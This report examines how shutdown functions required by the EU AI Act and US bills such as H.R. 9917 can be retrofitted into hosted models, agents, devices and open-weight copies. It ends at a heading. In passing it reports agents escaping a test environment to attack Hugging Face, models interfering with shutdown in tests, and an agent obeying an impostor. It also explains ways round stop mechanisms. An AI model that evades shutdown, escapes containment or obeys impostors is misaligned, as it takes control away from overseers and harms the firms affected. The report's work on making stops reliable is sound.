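# Building mandatory shutdown functions into AI systems already in use: technical feasibility and compliance cost

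## What a shutdown mandate asks for and which systems it reaches

A shutdown mandate is a legal duty for a firm to maintain a shutdown function, meaning the technical and organisational means to halt an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or part of it, on command. The European Union wrote such a duty into its AI Act in 2024, California's governor vetoed another in the same year, and members of the US Congress proposed several more in 2026. Sponsors and newspapers mostly call the function a "kill switch". Many of the systems that these laws and bills are meant to cover went into use before any such duty applied to them, so compliance may mean a retrofit, which adds the function to a system that customers already rely on.

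The difficulty of a retrofit depends on how the system runs and who runs it. A modern AI system is built around a model, which consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it. The developer is the firm that builds the model or system. EU law uses the term provider for the firm that places the system on the market, which is often the same company. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or services, such as a bank or a hospital. Some systems are agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, browsers and payment services. Agents are a large part of why lawmakers took up the subject in 2026, because they can execute code and move money as well as generate text, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu explained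 in its account of one bill.

### Four forms of existing system

An existing system is one already on the market or in use when a mandate takes effect. If it lacks a shutdown function that meets the mandate, it is a legacy system. Existing systems come in roughly four forms, which differ in who can halt them.

A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it over a network. The developer can stop answering requests, so a hosted model nearly always has some shutdown function, but it may be crude. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

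An agent run by a deployer is harder to classify because it is split between two servers. A program on one server plans the task and calls the tools, while the model that does the reasoning runs on the other. According to Perez, different firms ordinarily operate the two servers, and stopping either leaves the other running.

Manufacturers can also build a model into a product that safety rules already govern, such as a medical device, a vehicle or an industrial machine. A sudden halt may itself be dangerous in these products, which is why it matters legally whether the system can reach a safe state, a condition in which the halted system and whatever depends on it cause no further harm.

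The last form is the downloaded copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to take and run. The developer keeps no way to switch off the copies. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

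These forms overlap in practice. A hospital may run an agent that calls a hosted model one day and a downloaded one the next, and a duty that fits the hosted model may apply to no one when the model is downloaded.

### Function, authority and decision

The phrase "kill switch" covers three separate things: a means of stopping the system, the authority to order its use, and the decision to use it. Perez describes an accident in which the first two were in place but nobody made the decision. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Any rider had the authority to press the marked stop button beside the escalator, but people went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. The man died ten days later.

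Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, divides the matter more finely, into four dimensions. Technical affordances concern what can be interrupted, and interruption authority concerns who may stop what. Epistemic triggers concern the evidence that justifies a stop, and epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts in judging it. A shutdown mandate deals with the first dimension, but whether anyone uses the resulting shutdown function well depends on the other three.

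The bills before Congress differ in whether they require a shutdown function, give the government power to order a halt, or do both. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), would leave its activation to the companies. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would require a shutdown function in one subsection and, in another, let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use after a defined incident.

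The authority to order a shutdown can also affect what a firm has to build. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk. A company would therefore need a way to receive the Secretary's identification, match it to its own records and act on it. The company's staff would still carry out any stop the government ordered. Anadolu points out that the bill gives the department no access to developers' servers and creates no shutdown button in a government building.

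### The main legal wordings

Three texts show how differently lawmakers have described the function.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | California S.B. 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Enacted 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Who must have the function | The provider | The developer; also the operator of a computing cluster | A company that operates the technology, offers it to others and passes a revenue test |
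| What it must do | Let a human overseer intervene, or interrupt the system by a "stop" button or similar procedure | Promptly enact a "full shutdown" | Stop inference; end user access; suspend particular accounts, users or use patterns; shut down |
| Which systems | High-risk systems | "Covered" models and the derivatives that the developer controls | Systems whose training compute would cost over $100 million |
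| Required end state | A "safe state", undefined | Training, model and controlled derivatives have all ceased to operate | None stated |
| Public power to order its use | None over the button itself | None in the shutdown duty | Yes, after a "covered incident" |

The European wording is the only one of the three that requires the system to halt in a safe state. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the deployer's staff interrupt it, and the instructions for use must explain how the oversight measures work. Perez observes that the Act does not define a safe state or specify how to reach one. He also notes that if another firm sells a high-risk system under its own name or alters it heavily, the provider's duties pass to that firm, even if the model's original developer continues to operate it. The firm that must supply the stop function can therefore be less able to do so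 than the original developer.

S.B. 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer had to write down in advance the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown, and to take into account the risk that doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The definition excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, in effect an acknowledgment that a developer cannot recall a downloaded copy.

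H.R. 9917 divides the shutdown function into four capabilities. Suspending a single account, user or use pattern is probably the hardest for a firm whose existing control works only on the whole service. Anthropic's difficulty in June was with this kind of selective control. The last capability, to "shut down such technology", is the vaguest. The bill defines nine terms but not this one, so it is unclear what else a company must do once it has stopped inference and ended all access. It might have to remove the weights from its servers, or it might have to do nothing more. S.B. 1047 included a definition that settled this point.

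The four capabilities are also only a minimum. The Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would write the binding rule and would have to consider a graduated response. The bill lists the possible measures: throttling inference speed, user access or the allocation of computing power; disabling a single capability; suspending the system; shutting it down; and transferring operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

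Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, throttling and fallback are compulsory only if the Secretary's rule requires them, but accounts of the bill tend to present this list as a set of requirements. Ted Lieu's office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a duty to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", and Anadolu likewise says companies must be able to reduce computing power and disable capabilities. Whether these measures are compulsory matters considerably to a developer estimating compliance costs, because throttling a hosted model is a change to the developer's own servers, while a fallback for a customer's operation depends on systems the customer owns. The timetable adds to the uncertainty, since the binding rule is due 90 days after enactment and the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down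 are due only after 180.

### Which systems the wordings reach

The EU AI Act selects systems by use, so a small model that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a far larger one that answers general questions may not be. H.R. 9917 selects systems by size, using two tests that apply together.

The first test is whether the system's development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary. What the developer actually paid is irrelevant, so a company that trains on its own chips cannot escape the test by showing that it spent less. The bill does not specify the date at which to take the price. If cloud computing gets cheaper, a model that was over the threshold when it was trained might later fall below it.

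The second test applies to the company, which must operate the technology or a system that incorporates it, and must make the technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so read literally, the revenue condition would exempt the newest and most capable systems until the following January or later, unless "such technology" covers a developer's whole line of models. The bill has CISA update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary could therefore fix this problem, and the dollar figures are best read as starting values.

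Of the four forms of existing system, the hosted model clearly meets the tests. Whether the duty applies to an agent depends on who runs it. A company that sells an agent service built on another firm's large model operates a system that incorporates covered technology, and would itself be subject to the duty if it had enough revenue. An ordinary deployer that runs an agent for its own staff would not be, because it offers nothing to third parties, even though it controls the server from which the agent acts. The maker of a medical device that contains a small model meets neither test. For downloaded copies, a developer that only publishes weights may not "operate" anything in the bill's sense. The bill leaves the matter to rulemaking and lists how weights become available among the factors for the Secretary to consider.

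The European wording covers almost the opposite set of systems. It applies to the regulated product and the high-risk agent whatever their size, and to a downloaded model once a firm builds it into a high-risk system, since that firm is then the provider. Article 14 does not cover a general-purpose hosted model with no high-risk use. For such a model, Article 93 of the Act instead gives the European Commission the power to require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

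When Senator Rand Paul objected to Kennedy's bill in September, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug-prescription analysis, and warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. Thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would exclude most medical software, but a rule that selects systems by use, as the European one does, may well include it. European lawmakers intended this, because they wanted a human to be able to intervene where a failure hurts someone.

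Neither approach clearly covers a model that its developer is still testing internally. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. H.R. 9917 followed within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill defines a covered incident as one outside structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, but the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

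### Binding law so far

The most systematic count of existing stop requirements is by Perez (version dated 4 October 2026), who found a binding requirement in seven of forty AI governance instruments: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures (one from 2023 on generative AI services and one from 2026 on human-like interactive services), two South Korean framework acts, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

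The number depends on his rules for counting. The forty are instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, together with technical standards and corporate frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit a type of output. He counted a provision if it empowered someone to order an interruption of the system or the service, or required someone to carry one out or make one possible. He also counted orders to cease a violation where obeying might mean ceasing to provide the system, but not measures against a single user. He included enacted laws that are not yet in force, and he concedes that the list is probably incomplete.

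Two groups among the forty entries make the law look thinner than it is. Thirteen are similar statutes on companion chatbots from twelve US states, none of which requires an operator to end a conversation. If they count as one entry, the ratio rises from seven in forty to seven in twenty-eight. Another nine are technical standards and corporate frameworks, few of which have the force of law.

The numerator is generous, though, because several of the seven have little to do with halting an AI system. California's AI Transparency Act, operative since 2 August 2026, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within ninety-six hours if it knows that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for every other licensee. The Chinese measures provide for stopping unlawful content or suspending a service. Perez counts only three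 of the seven as aimed at a system in operation: the EU AI Act, the older of the two Korean acts and the Vietnamese law.

Of those three laws, only the EU AI Act, in Article 14, plainly requires a provider to design a stop function into the system, so the statutes offer very little experience with compliance. The older Korean act, on "intelligent informatization", lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister in charge may only recommend that firms adopt the shutdown measure, so an agency could ask a firm to use a function that no rule had required it to build. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to rectify, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, but doesn't specify the technical means they would need to do so.

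### Where the American bills stand

No federal shutdown mandate had passed by late November 2026. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and it was unclear whether it would get a floor vote before 3 January 2027. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted the bill passed before the session ended. If it does not pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

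Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move. The next day Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but Paul's objection blocked it. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy refused as a delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, as ITPro records. No later action on either bill is known. A broader compromise did not emerge that month either. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election.

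Sources disagree about when the Stop Rogue AI Act was introduced. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, announces the introduction on 9 September, ITPro gives 15 September, and WLRN still listed it on 16 September among bills awaiting formal introduction. Its status after September is unclear. Unlike the other two bills, it is aimed mainly at the organisations on whose networks agents run, a group that H.R. 9917 mostly leaves out. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on how organisations can find the agents on their networks, verify who built them and revoke their access at any time. Only federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

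California has no general shutdown mandate either. A narrower bill, A.B. 1988 of 2026, would have required companion chatbots to stop generating conversation after a user's second credible expression of crisis within seventy-two hours, until a human moderator had reviewed it. Perez lists the bill as not enacted as of October 2026. The state's frontier-model law, S.B. 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, but it gives no one the authority to interrupt the model. States' room to go further depends partly on the federal Frontier Act, H.R. 9925, which as introduced would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown functions, so a successor to S.B. 1047 might survive the Act.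 An outline that co-sponsor Lori Trahan released on 19 November would also keep state laws that protect more than the federal one.

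## Engineering analysis: where a running AI system can be stopped and what must be added

An operator can stop an agent because its model is separate from the program that carries out the model's requests. When asked to send an email, the model only generates a request, and the program that holds the email account sends it. That program is conventional software, so, as Perez argues, an operator can stop it by conventional means whatever the model generates. The operator can revoke the program's credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to reach other services), close an account or cut a connection. Most of what a firm has to add to an existing system therefore goes into the software around the model.

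### Six points of interruption

Perez lists six points at which someone can halt a running agent. He does not claim the list is complete, and the points are not listed in shutdown order.

| Point | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The model generates no further output | The program, which may still carry out instructions it has received |
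| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program loses access to a tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops | The model, for everyone else who calls it; the program too, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with the tool calls it has already issued |
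| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The operator loses access to computing power | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment goes dead | Anything on other equipment, including tasks the agent has passed on |

A provider can halt the model for one account by refusing to generate output, while its servers keep answering everyone else. Halting the servers ends the service for every customer. In both cases the agent stops receiving answers, but its program keeps running and will switch to a second model if the deployer has configured one as a backup.

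The tool interfaces are closest to the actual harm. A deployer can withdraw an agent's access to the payment service without removing its access to the product catalogue, and doesn't need the model developer's help. But an agent may have several routes to the same result. If it loses the purchasing interface, for example, it may still be able to email a supplier. Shutting down the agent's server removes this problem because the agent stops running. However, cloud management software commonly restarts programs that fail, so the operator must also disable the restart.

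Stopping a system through its processors or power supply is much less selective. Controls built into chips are still proposals. Cutting the power works immediately, but it also shuts down everything else running on the same equipment and, as Perez points out, may corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

The breakout of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 revealed a seventh point. The agents had exchanged messages through a shared repository of software components that OpenAI had meant them only to read. Closing the repository would have cut them off from one another, though each could have continued alone.

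Halting an agent at any of these points does not undo what it has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments and changing records. One firm also rarely controls all of these points. The deployer usually controls the interfaces and perhaps the server the program runs on. Shutting down both, starting with the interfaces, is probably enough for most emergencies. Closing the interfaces prevents new effects while the program is still available for inspection, and shutting down the server then prevents the program from finding a way around the closed interfaces. If the deployer cannot act, for instance because an attacker has taken over its systems, the model provider can still refuse the agent's requests.

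### Finding the system and controlling its actions

A retrofit starts with an inventory, because a firm has to locate a system before it can stop it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that firms should identify where models sit in their critical processes, which providers those processes rely on, and what data and systems connect to them. For an agent, the inventory must also cover what Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call "carriers", meaning anything that can preserve or exercise the agent's authority after the original process has ended. Their examples include child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, reservations and webhooks (addresses at which one service notifies another automatically). Their proposed procedure for proving that an agent has stopped covers only registered carriers and services, so it leaves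 out any that the inventory missed.

The firm then needs a control point, a place where it can refuse the agent's actions. One option is a gateway, a server that every tool call must pass through and that an operator can set to refuse all calls. The other is to give the agent credentials that the firm can revoke. If the agent has started sub-agents, however, stopping it may require a separate intervention on each one, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt has noted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design that avoids this by making the revocation of one credential also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. NVIDIA's OpenShell already does part of this. When an operator restarts a sandbox (a closed-off environment for an agent), the program issues new credentials and the old ones stop working.

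A deployer might hope to avoid this work by using the cancel command in its agent framework, the software kit used to build the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested that command in six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs were very small and contained no model, so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the result. Each program cancelled a run while a tool was working, and Khan checked whether the tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

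In all six frameworks, the action went through despite the cancel command in at least one configuration. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate strand of execution that the command could not interrupt. Three of those five cancelled cleanly when Khan wrote the tool in a style that Python can interrupt. The sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, let the action through even then.

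Time limits were no more reliable. Three frameworks notified the caller that time had run out, but the action still took effect. Two of those three have no time limit of their own, so Khan had to impose one from outside. CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished. OpenAI's kit rejected a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt, which is arguably the least misleading behaviour of the six.

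These tests show that the failure exists and how it happens, but they do not measure how often it occurs in commercial use. Khan rates it as limited because each cancelled run lets through one action that was already in progress. A deployer stopping a thousand running copies could still have many such actions at once.

His remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve each action before it takes effect. In his tests, the gate blocked every failure he had found and added about a millisecond to each write. These results need independent confirmation because he was testing his own gate. The main condition is that every action must go through the gate, which is hard to ensure in a legacy system. A tool that writes to a shared file system, or passes data to another program on the same machine, may be able to bypass it. A firm retrofitting an old agent has to find and close each of these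 paths.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the gate should also be placed where it works regardless of what the model does.

### Queued and half-finished work

A stop command can appear to have fully succeeded while some of the work continues. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees that the local process has ended. But a worker program on another machine still picks up the message and completes the reserved transaction.

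The three signs were accurate, but each covered only part of the system. In MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use to communicate with tools and one another, cancellation is a request that the receiving service may be too late to carry out. Revoking a token disables that token but may not affect another credential created with it or a job the provider has already accepted. The end of one process does not show that any others have stopped.

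Zhu and Wang propose combining two measures. The operator first makes a "cut", after which nobody can issue new authority under the old permission. Each service that receives the agent's actions then installs a "fence", which rejects any action that still relies on the old permission when it is about to take effect. In their tests, three runs that used only cancellation or only a cut let an already scheduled action through, while two runs that used both a cut and fences blocked it. The tests ran on a small simulated system with no outside providers, so they support the method's logic more than its practicality.

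A fence requires help from whoever runs the receiving service, so a deployer can install one in its own purchasing database but not in a supplier's. Zhu and Wang accept this limit. Their procedure returns "indeterminate" when a service offers no reliable way to check, and it never treats a timeout as proof of success. A retrofit could usefully copy this feature even without the rest of the protocol, because an operator who sees "unknown" rather than "stopped" beside a supplier's name will telephone the supplier.

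A shutdown can also stop too much. The worker program in the example may be serving a second task under a separate, valid permission, and deleting the worker would end both tasks. The shutdown function therefore needs a record of which permission each task relies on, and few firms are likely to have kept one for systems they built before anyone asked for such records.

Actions that the agent has started but not finished need separate treatment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback function that returns the agent to an earlier saved state and carries out a compensating action, such as cancelling an order, for each step that has already taken effect. Of its six types of intervention, it describes rollback as the most demanding for the software that runs the agent. An existing agent may not save its states, in which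 case the deployer has to add this function and work out a compensating action for each kind of step. Some steps, such as sending an email that someone has since read, have no compensating action.

Delaying the irreversible step is often easier. Perez suggests holding a transfer before settlement, keeping a deletion recoverable or queuing a message for release, so that an authorised person has time to intervene. He would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. A deployer that already has a gateway can add such a delay there without rewriting the agent.

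### Stop categories and the safe state

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

The standard does not cover software agents, so it can be applied to them only by analogy. An agent's closest equivalent to a power supply is its ability to act, which depends on a running process and valid credentials. A category 0 stop would immediately end the process and revoke the credentials. This is fast, but it may leave an order placed but unpaid or a database half updated, and the last log entries may be lost. In a category 1 stop, the agent would accept no new tasks and would complete or reverse its open actions before the process ended and the credentials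 were revoked. In a category 2 stop, the agent would stop acting but keep its process and credentials. This suits a suspected false alarm because work can resume quickly, but the agent is then only as safe as the mechanism that holds it. Khan's results are a reason not to rely on the framework's own controls to hold it.

A category 1 stop is the usual ideal in machinery, but it has a drawback when the agent itself is the source of the danger. A deployer that suspects an attacker of controlling its purchasing agent does not want the agent to finish its open orders. In software, something other than the agent can wind down its work, which is often impossible in a machine because it may need its drive motor to come to rest. A gateway can immediately refuse everything the agent sends, and a separate program with its own credentials can then settle the open orders. The agent gets a category 0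 stop, while the business process around it gets something close to category 1.

Either way, the firm has to define its own safe state in advance, since the EU AI Act does not. In a process plant, for example, engineers define the safe state by specifying which valves are open and which are closed. The plant's automatic shutdown system, as Perez describes it, consists of sensors, control logic and valves that bring the plant to that state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common arrangement, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards that state.

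A comparable definition of the safe state for a purchasing agent might be that no order can leave the firm without a human's approval, and that each open order is confirmed, cancelled or on a list that staff already have. An engineer can test each of these conditions. For a model that helps to steer a vehicle, the safe state is probably a controlled halt away from traffic, and something other than the model has to be able to bring it about. "No further output" would be a poor definition here, because the vehicle would still be moving.

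### The fallback

Damage caused by an AI system can continue after the system is stopped. Perez describes a hypothetical energy-allocation agent that diverts power from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity takes days to return, so the population needs a fallback in the meantime.

Perez proposes that the fallback maintain a minimum level of service, set sector by sector, such as enough for a hospital to triage patients or a bank to authorise payments. This is more realistic for a retrofit than maintaining full service. If an agent has been processing thousands of orders an hour, the remaining purchasing staff cannot match it by hand, but they may be able to handle the fifty orders that keep a factory running. The firm has to choose those fifty beforehand and make sure staff still know the manual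 procedure.

H.R. 9917 also mentions switching to an earlier version. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as feasible with tools that developers already use to release and withdraw software. In ITPro, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio advises customers to have alternative models available so that losing one does not stop a workflow.

An earlier version or another firm's model is a good fallback if the fault came from the model's latest update. If the fault lies in the agent's program, its credentials or the data it reads, a replacement model will receive the same instructions and may well repeat the mistake. An automatic switch to a second model can also undo a stop that someone ordered for good reason. The deployer should therefore be able to disable the automatic switch with the same command that stops the agent.

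### Authenticating the command, keeping the logs and testing

Attackers can also exploit a shutdown function. Perez reports a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers, which are meant to bring the plant to a safe state.

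The system that receives a stop command therefore has to verify who sent it and whether that person may order that particular stop. Perez argues that both this check and the mechanism that carries out the stop should operate independently of the agent, so that the agent can neither decide whether the command is valid nor disable the mechanism. Strict checks can delay a stop. If two managers must approve it and one is asleep, the agent keeps running until that manager is woken. For equipment that can injure people nearby, Perez proposes a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. His example is a connected oven that overheats while the only person at home is a child with no account. One product can have both kinds of control, since a button on the oven gives a distant attacker no access to other ovens.

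Logs need protection from both the agent and the stop itself. An agent that can edit its own records can leave investigators without reliable ones, and an abrupt halt can lose whatever the program had not yet saved. Copying each entry to separate storage as the agent works addresses both problems, provided the agent can add entries there but cannot change them. Of the American proposals that Perez examined, only H.R. 9917 would require a company to preserve the model weights and telemetry (operating data) after an ordered stop.

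The last step is testing, which must be repeated because every new tool or sub-agent may open a path that the last test did not cover. Khan's results and those of Zhu and Wang both suggest that the tester should look for late actions at the receiving services, since the agent's own report that it has stopped may be wrong. A useful test is to send the real shutdown command to a copy of the system that works with dummy accounts, and record the time until the last action arrives. According to Perez, Microsoft similarly tells developers in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach all endpoints.

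### How the difficulty varies

The control point is easy to find for a hosted model, because every request already passes through the provider's servers and can be refused there. *Beyond Training* counts four vendors that already offer a partial off-switch, and finds documented procedures for throttling, suspending and terminating service. Some of these procedures are less relevant to an emergency than they sound. The one it cites for Amazon's Bedrock service is the standard process for retiring a product, in which customers get notice and help moving to another. That process is sensible for withdrawing an old model over some months, but it does not show that Amazon can stop a dangerous one in minutes.

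Queued work is also a smaller problem for a hosted model that only answers questions, because an unanswered question does not affect anyone else's records. Selective suspension and the fallback are harder. The provider may not know which customers use the model for work that cannot wait, and it cannot set up a manual procedure inside a customer's hospital.

The deployer of an AI agent knows the business process and can prepare a fallback for it, but has to trace the agent's tools, credentials, sub-agents and queued jobs, some of them in other firms' systems. Adding a shutdown function is a modest project if the agent works only inside one company, through a handful of tools with separate credentials. It is much harder if the agent has run for two years under an employee's login, because revoking the login also locks out the employee, and the log may not distinguish the agent's actions from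 the employee's.

In a regulated product such as a medical device, the inventory of connections tends to be short, and the manufacturer usually has it on file. Establishing a safe state is harder, because the manufacturer has to show that the device remains safe if the model stops at any moment in its operation, including the worst one, and that the added stop function does not create a hazard of its own. A device may also be offline when a remote stop command is sent, so the command would arrive late or not at all. This is a good reason to build the stop function into the device itself.

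### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 instances of a purchasing agent (all figures here are invented). Each instance places one order every ten minutes, so together they place 100 a minute. At any moment, 500 orders are in a queue, about five minutes' work. Then a corrupted price file causes the agents to order the wrong goods.

The number of orders completed after the danger begins is

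*N = R × (T₁ + T₂ + T₃) + Q*

where *R* is the rate of orders per minute, *T₁* the time to detect the problem, *T₂* the time to decide on a stop, *T₃* the time for the stop to reach every instance, and *Q* the number of orders already queued. Not all of these orders need be harmful, since some of the queued ones date from before the fault. *N* measures exposure.

Without a shutdown function, staff notice the problem after 30 minutes, take 20 minutes to decide, and need 40 more to log in to each server and disable the agents. The total is 100 × 90 + 500, or 9,500 orders. A central switch cuts the last step from 40 minutes to one.

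| Arrangement | Detect (min) | Decide (min) | Propagate (min) | Queued orders that still complete | Orders completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff disable each server by hand | 30 | 20 | 40 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Central switch | 30 | 20 | 1 | 500 | 5,600 |
| Central switch that also blocks the queue | 30 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 5,100 |
| No switch, better monitoring | 10 | 20 | 40 | 500 | 7,500 |
| Central switch, automatic detection and decision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 800 |

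The switch shortens only *T₃*, which here prevents 3,900 orders, about 41 per cent of the total. With the switch in place, detection and decision account for 50 of the remaining 51 minutes, so a faster switch would make almost no difference. A retailer with more money to spend would gain more by spending it on monitoring, or on settling in advance who may order a stop and on what evidence. Blocking the queue matters little while people take most of an hour to react, but once detection and decision are automatic, the queue accounts for 500 of the 800 orders.

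Some evidence suggests that detection can be quick. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Results from a test environment may not carry over to a retailer's price files. An automatic stop will also sometimes halt a system that is working properly.

Throttling lets the retailer act before anyone is sure there is a problem. Suppose the monitoring system detects a problem at minute 30 and automatically cuts the agents to a tenth of their normal speed, which takes one minute to reach them. They place 3,100 orders in the first 31 minutes and 200 in the next 20, while the managers decide and the full stop takes effect. Including the queue, the total is 3,800, compared with 5,600 without throttling. If the alarm is false, the retailer loses only some speed for part of the morning.

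The example assumes that *R* stays constant, but it may not when an agent is faulty. If the corrupted file caused each instance to order ten times as often, the central switch would still leave 51,000 orders plus the queue. A permanent limit on orders per minute at the gateway would prevent this, even before anyone noticed a problem.

### The objection that AI is too widely embedded

Under H.R. 9917 and the EU AI Act, a company has to find only its own system, and its contracts, credentials and server records can help it do so. Charlotte Wilson argues in ITPro that AI runs on so many devices and networks that nobody could find all of it. That would be a decisive objection to a duty to switch off AI in general, but no lawmaker has proposed one.

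How strongly her objection applies to the narrower duty depends on the form of the system. A phone app that sends its questions to a hosted model stops working when the provider refuses the requests, so nobody has to find the phone. The provider cannot stop a downloaded model that runs entirely on the phone, so her objection holds almost in full there. Agents fall in between because the deployer has to search only one organisation's systems, though this can still take a long time if staff have set up agents without telling anyone.

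Wilson had in mind an AI attack on national infrastructure, and this case exposes a different weakness in the narrower duty. A duty to stop one named system helps only once someone can identify that system. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, at its own interfaces, without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, by Perez's account. A switch at OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face during those four days.

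In the same article, Barlet warns that workflows built on a model could fail overnight if it suddenly became unavailable. Wilson, Barlet and Guccione all work for firms that sell security products, which may lead them to overstate the problem, but the engineering supports Barlet on this point. Stopping a system causes more disruption when more processes depend on it, and a provider's switch does nothing to reduce that. Only the organisations that rely on the system can build the fallbacks.

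## Engineering analysis: systems the developer can no longer reach

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop the model. The weights contain no program that could receive a stop command, and the software that runs them does not need to contact the developer. If the developer later releases a version with a new control, anyone who has the old file can keep using it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody can recall or patch an open-weight model after its release.

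A developer could in principle build a control into the weights before publishing them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list two such controls: models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist further training. They rate both at low readiness, their grade for ideas without functional prototypes. Neither would change the files people already have, so a mandate covering existing copies has to act on something other than the weights, such as the download page, the licence, the server or the chip.

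### How many copies exist, and where they run

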